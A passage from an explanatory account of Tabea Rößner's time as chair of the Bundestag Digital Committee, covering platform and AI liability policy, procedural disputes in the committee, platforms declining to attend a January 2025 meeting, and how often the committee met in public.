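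These two positions are not fully consistent. A platform can sell advertising next to an unlawful video for days before anyone reports it. To keep the platform from profiting, the law would also have to deal with the money earned before the report, which Rößner did not discuss.

Andree also wanted to split companies like YouTube into one firm that runs the platform and another that produces content, and to cap the market share of platforms that shape political opinion at 30 percent. Rößner called these ideas sensible in principle but asked how a firm that only ran the infrastructure would make money. Charging content providers, she said, could endanger net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic alike, and put smaller services at a disadvantage. She also found it unclear how anyone would measure market share, or what should happen to a platform that exceeded the cap.

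She was more willing to support smaller changes. She said a rule against hiding posts that link to other websites would be a suitable way to make it easier for users to leave a platform. She was also sympathetic to a ban on microtargeting, which uses people's personal data to aim advertising at them. She pointed to Dutch experience showing that services can fund themselves with advertising based only on the content of the page. But there had been no majority in the EU for such a ban. The Digital Services Act bans microtargeting only when it uses sensitive data or is aimed at minors.

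Generative AI came up once, when the interviewer, Lukas Erbrich, mentioned it as an example of a fast-changing market and asked about Andree's proposal for a task force that could issue provisional rules quickly. Rößner was doubtful. She said that an authority can't make what amounts to law, and that even provisional decisions in individual cases need a basis in legislation that sets clear limits. She could imagine such decisions in acute danger, but said there must be no blank cheque. Her answer was about constitutional law and didn't address AI itself. She had called that May for a supervisor with clout, and this answer suggests that she wanted parliament to define the supervisor's powers in advance, even if that slowed regulation down.

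### From the cancellation button to AI liability

Rößner made most of her consumer demands before she became chair, and they had nothing to do with AI. In 2021 she had called for a right to repair, shorter contract terms and tougher action against telephone rip-offs. She wanted sales and comparison platforms to be more transparent, to curb hidden advertising and misleading offers. She also wanted a cancellation button. A study she had commissioned found that companies made customers cancel in writing or confirm by phone, and that some customers gave up in frustration.

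Of Rößner's consumer protection themes, only transparency and enforcement carried over to her statements on AI in the committee. The demand to label AI content resembles the demand for platforms to disclose advertising, since both are meant to let people know what they are looking at. Her call for effective market supervision in the 2023 opening statement fits her earlier complaint that consumer law was poorly enforced online, though she made the call as committee chair.

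Like the cancellation button, the AI liability directive would have helped people who have a right but can't use it in practice. Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult without access to the system. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to make this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

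Rößner had asked only that the proposed AI Liability Directive be kept under consideration and fit the AI Act. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

A revised EU directive on product liability fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, in products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it too makes it easier to get evidence and prove a case. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who is refused a flat or a loan because of an AI system's faulty assessment still has to rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law or the ordinary rules on fault.

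## How the chair's work was judged

Few people published a verdict on Rößner's chairmanship. In *Der Hausbesuch*, published in the newspaper taz, Treblin (2026) credits her with strengthening consumer rights over four terms in parliament. This praise applies more to her work as a politician than to her work as chair, because she led the committee only in the last of those terms and her best-known consumer success, the cancellation button, came earlier.

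The most detailed figures cover the government's work rather than Rößner's, since a committee chair can't complete a ministry's projects. The digital industry association Bitkom tracked 334 digital projects from the coalition agreement and the government's digital strategy between August 2023 and February 2025. Its *Monitor Digitalpolitik* (2025) lists 126 as completed (38 percent), 173 as started and 35 as not begun. The coalition had also lost most of the last year of its term.

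The CDU/CSU, then in opposition, judged the coalition more harshly. It said the coalition's digital policy had little or no effect and demanded a fresh start before the government's digital summit in Jena, Das Parlament reported.

Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke, who like Rößner left parliament in 2025, looked back on her eight years there in an interview, heise online's *Anke Domscheit-Berg*. She blamed the lack of digital expertise at the very top of government and said Chancellor Olaf Scholz had shown no interest in the subject. She valued the hearings, to which she had invited experts from groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. She didn't mention Rößner. This means little, since the interviewer had asked about policy, but the two had argued about procedure at least twice.

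### Speaking time and budget papers

The first of these arguments came on 13 December 2023. Die Linke had just lost its status as a parliamentary group, which made Domscheit-Berg an advisory member. She could speak once per item, for half a group's speaking time and at most two minutes. She asked how this worked when a debate had two rounds, and Rößner answered that she would get half of the first round.

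Domscheit-Berg objected that the others could then set two minutes for the first round and five for the second, leaving her with one minute in all. According to the Bundestag minutes, she called this "hochgradig undemokratisch" (highly undemocratic) and wanted her objection on record. She proposed counting all the rounds together and keeping the two-minute cap.

Rößner replied that the committee had devised the rule for Joana Cotar, the other member without a group, and that nobody had raised concerns then. Tobias Bacherle of the Greens said the first round had never been the shorter one and nobody planned to change that, though he admitted that the text didn't guarantee it. Jens Zimmermann of the SPD, who was angrier, called the insinuation completely out of line and said the coordinators could have fixed the time at one minute if they had wanted to harm her. He said three members without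 a group could together get six minutes in a debate where a group of ten got four, and added that the SPD and the CDU/CSU might want to renegotiate speaking times.

That afternoon's debate on the AI Act had two rounds of three minutes. Domscheit-Berg's proposal would have given her two minutes instead of one and a half, while the ten SPD members shared six minutes. Her case for more time was therefore weak, but she was right about the wording, which relied on an unwritten habit to keep the rule fair and could have been fixed with one more sentence. The committee adopted the text unchanged, with the AfD voting against. Domscheit-Berg, as an advisory member, had no vote. Her criticism was mainly of the committee and its coordinators, who had agreed on the rule that morning, while Rößner's role was to defend it.

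At the same meeting, Reinhard Brandl criticized the coalition over late budget amendments. The committee had voted on one set of amendments at its previous meeting, and a new set then replaced them. Rößner said the new papers arrived two minutes after that meeting ended, when everyone had left the video conference. She sent them to all the coordinators and asked for their views, but got no response.

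Zimmermann said he had seen no need to reply because he knew from the finance committee that the change merely separated the budget years 2023 and 2024. Brandl objected that nobody could have checked the new papers during the government's question time, and that a committee's opinion is worthless if the text changes after the vote. He conceded that the CDU/CSU would probably have opposed the amendments or abstained whatever they contained. Zimmermann and Rößner both agreed with him about the procedure, though Rößner could not set the deadlines. Her email had at least given the groups a chance to ask for another vote, but hardly enough time to use it.

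### Must experts answer the AfD?

A complaint in December 2024 concerned the chair's own duties more directly. In *Offener Brief betreffend die Antwortfreiheit in Sachverständigenanhörungen* (2024), Aline Blankertz, Kirsten Bock, Stefan Brink and 25 other experts objected to a new passage in the invitations to hearings. All of them had testified before the Digital Committee or other Bundestag committees, and one, Jürgen Geuter, had spoken at the AI hearing in 2022. They addressed the letter to Bundestag president Bärbel Bas, Rößner and the chairs of all the other committees.

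The passage told experts that, by decades of parliamentary practice, they answer questions from every group and every member without a group, because their expertise serves the whole committee. The signatories understood it as a response to the AfD, which had complained to the Council of Elders after experts refused to answer its members. The president and representatives of the groups organise parliament's work in the council. The news site netzpolitik.org also traced the change to the council in *Sachverständige wehren sich gegen AfD-Antwortzwang*. Rößner's committee was apparently applying a decision made above it.

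The experts argued that their knowledge was available to everyone, in writing and in person, but that this didn't oblige them to answer every question. Some had refused to answer, while others had commented on the political motive behind a question. In their view, demanding equal treatment made parties that stir up hatred against minorities look normal. They asked the Bundestag to delete the passage or recognise their freedom to decide, and they wanted to be able to rely on whoever chaired the hearing to protect them.

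That last request was difficult for Rößner. A chair has to be neutral between the parties, and a group that gets no answers loses much of the benefit of its question time. On the other hand, experts at an ordinary hearing are guests, and the quoted passage described a practice and contained no threat of a penalty. The word "Antwortzwang" (compulsion to answer) in netzpolitik.org's headline is stronger than the passage's wording.

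### The platforms' refusal

On 29 January 2025, less than four weeks before the federal election, the committee discussed how to enforce the Digital Services Act and protect the vote from disinformation. It had invited X, TikTok and Meta. Two days before the meeting, all three declined, saying they were very busy and the invitation had come too late. Rößner wrote to them again the next day because the meeting time had changed slightly. Only X replied, and it declined again.

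The Bundestag minutes show that Rößner was the first to protest, speaking from the chair. She said the committee had given its usual notice, and called the companies' absence "gelinde gesagt, nicht akzeptabel" (to put it mildly, not acceptable). Zimmermann spoke of contempt for parliament. Catarina dos Santos-Wintz of the CDU/CSU also called the absence outrageous, so Rößner had the support of the largest opposition group. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had threatened tariffs over European rules for platforms, and Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP thought this might explain why X and Meta saw no need to come.

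Renate Nikolay of the European Commission told the members that all the platforms, including X, had attended a round table on the election the previous Friday. This makes the companies' excuse less convincing. They may have put the regulators first because the Commission can fine them under the Digital Services Act. Nikolay said it had opened ten formal investigations.

Under the Basic Law, a Bundestag committee can require a federal minister to attend, but it can only invite a company. To summon company representatives as witnesses, the Bundestag would have to set up a committee of inquiry, which can fine witnesses who stay away. That was hardly realistic weeks before an election. The remaining option was publicity. The SPD and the Greens had requested a plenary debate for the following day, and Zimmermann warned that his group would remember the refusal when the companies next asked for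 a meeting.

Twitter, as X was then called, had sent a representative in February 2023 for an agenda item that the Bundestag did not mark as public. The livestream in 2025 may have deterred the companies, though none gave that as a reason.

The rest of the meeting went badly. Rößner asked the Greens' questions herself, apparently without handing over the chair, and moved on when her time ran out, although she still had a question for the head of the Federal Network Agency. Then the plenary suspended its session. It had just passed a CDU/CSU motion on migration with the AfD's votes, and the SPD and the Greens called emergency meetings of their groups. Zimmermann asked for a break but offered to let the others carry on without the SPD. Rößner said the guests couldn't stay long enough and ended the discussion. The remaining questions were to follow in writing.

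Domscheit-Berg had not yet spoken. She said she had requested the item in writing, that it was taking place only because of her, and that a cut in speaking time from five minutes to three would have left her with 90 seconds. Rößner replied that nobody had shortened the time and that the SPD and the Greens had brought in the item. The minutes show that Rößner had announced five minutes, which supports her account of the speaking time, but they don't show who first asked for the debate. Breaking off was partly a choice, given Zimmermann's offer, but Rößner's own group was one of the two calling its members away, so someone else might have had to preside.

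### Was the committee more open under Rößner?

In July 2025 the committee's practice under Rößner became a point of comparison in a dispute about its successor. The association D64 published a letter in which 21 civil society groups protested against plans to hold the new committee's meetings mainly in private. Ground News' *Courage for transparency* (2025) dates the letter to 10 July. In a press release quoted by Ermert, Elina Eickstädt of the Chaos Computer Club warned that closed meetings would leave outside experts able only to react to decisions. Anna Lührmann of the Greens, the new deputy chair, called the blanket rule "fatal". Both were criticising the new committee, but they assumed that the earlier practice had been better.

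Hansjörg Durz, the new chair, and Johannes Schätzl of the SPD denied that anything had changed. Schätzl said the old committee had not met in public either. Durz was more careful, citing the old committee's resolution of January 2023, which allowed it to open only individual agenda items to the public.

Nobody seems to have published a count of those items, but the records of ten regular meetings after the resolution allow a rough test. The 2023 records include the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2023), from March, and its *Protokollauszug der 52. Sitzung* (2023), from November. The 2024 records are four agendas, the Bundestag's *Die 59. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024) and those for the 64th, 70th and 79th meetings.

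| Meeting | Main items marked as public |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | None |
| 1 March 2023 | Network levy |
| 15 November 2023 | Housing minister; AI Safety Summit |
| 29 November 2023 | EU Data Act; EU rules on digital identity |
| 13 December 2023 | Digital minister; AI Act; initiative with France and Italy; AI action plan; AI in public administration |
| 13 March 2024 | A government report |
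| 15 May 2024 | EU rules on child abuse material |
| 25 September 2024 | Data protection commissioner |
| 18 December 2024 | None |
| 29 January 2025 | Internet Governance Forum; Digital Services Act and elections |

The committee opened at least one main item to the public at eight of the ten meetings. The sample probably overstates its openness, because several of the records are extracts that the Bundestag produced for the public parts of meetings. Items listed as public were not always debated. On 13 December 2023 the committee postponed one of the five items and dealt with another without discussion. But the agendas may leave out items that the committee opened on the day.

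Durz's account is therefore accurate, while Schätzl's gives the wrong impression. The formal rule was the same, but the committee under Rößner regularly voted to let the public in, often for ministers and major EU laws. It was less open when meeting companies. Neither the talk with Twitter in February 2023 nor the one planned with X in March 2024 was labelled public.

The coalition parties had made it easier to meet in public. Parliament's procedure committee held a hearing on their proposal in November 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 13. Sitzung in Geschäftsordnungsangelegenheiten* (2022). Two months later the Digital Committee, where the coalition had a majority, still chose to keep its meetings closed by default. The majority is responsible for that, since a chair can't open a meeting alone.

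The Bundestag sometimes published full minutes later, such as the *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) for the meeting of 15 November 2023. But later minutes don't help an expert who wants to correct a mistake before the committee votes.

The Digital Committee also compares well with the Environment Committee of the same term, which seems to have opened ordinary meetings to the public much less often. According to the Bundestag's *Chronik Umweltausschuss*, the Environment Committee met 90 times and held 18 public meetings, 16 of which were hearings. The comparison is rough because the chronicle counts meetings, not individual agenda items.

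Under Durz, the new committee has also opened some agenda items to the public. In November 2025 it publicly discussed a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025). In January 2026 it held a public session with the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, as recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026). Both meetings came after the protest, which may have had some effect, but two meetings are too few to tell whether the new committee is less open than Rößner's was.
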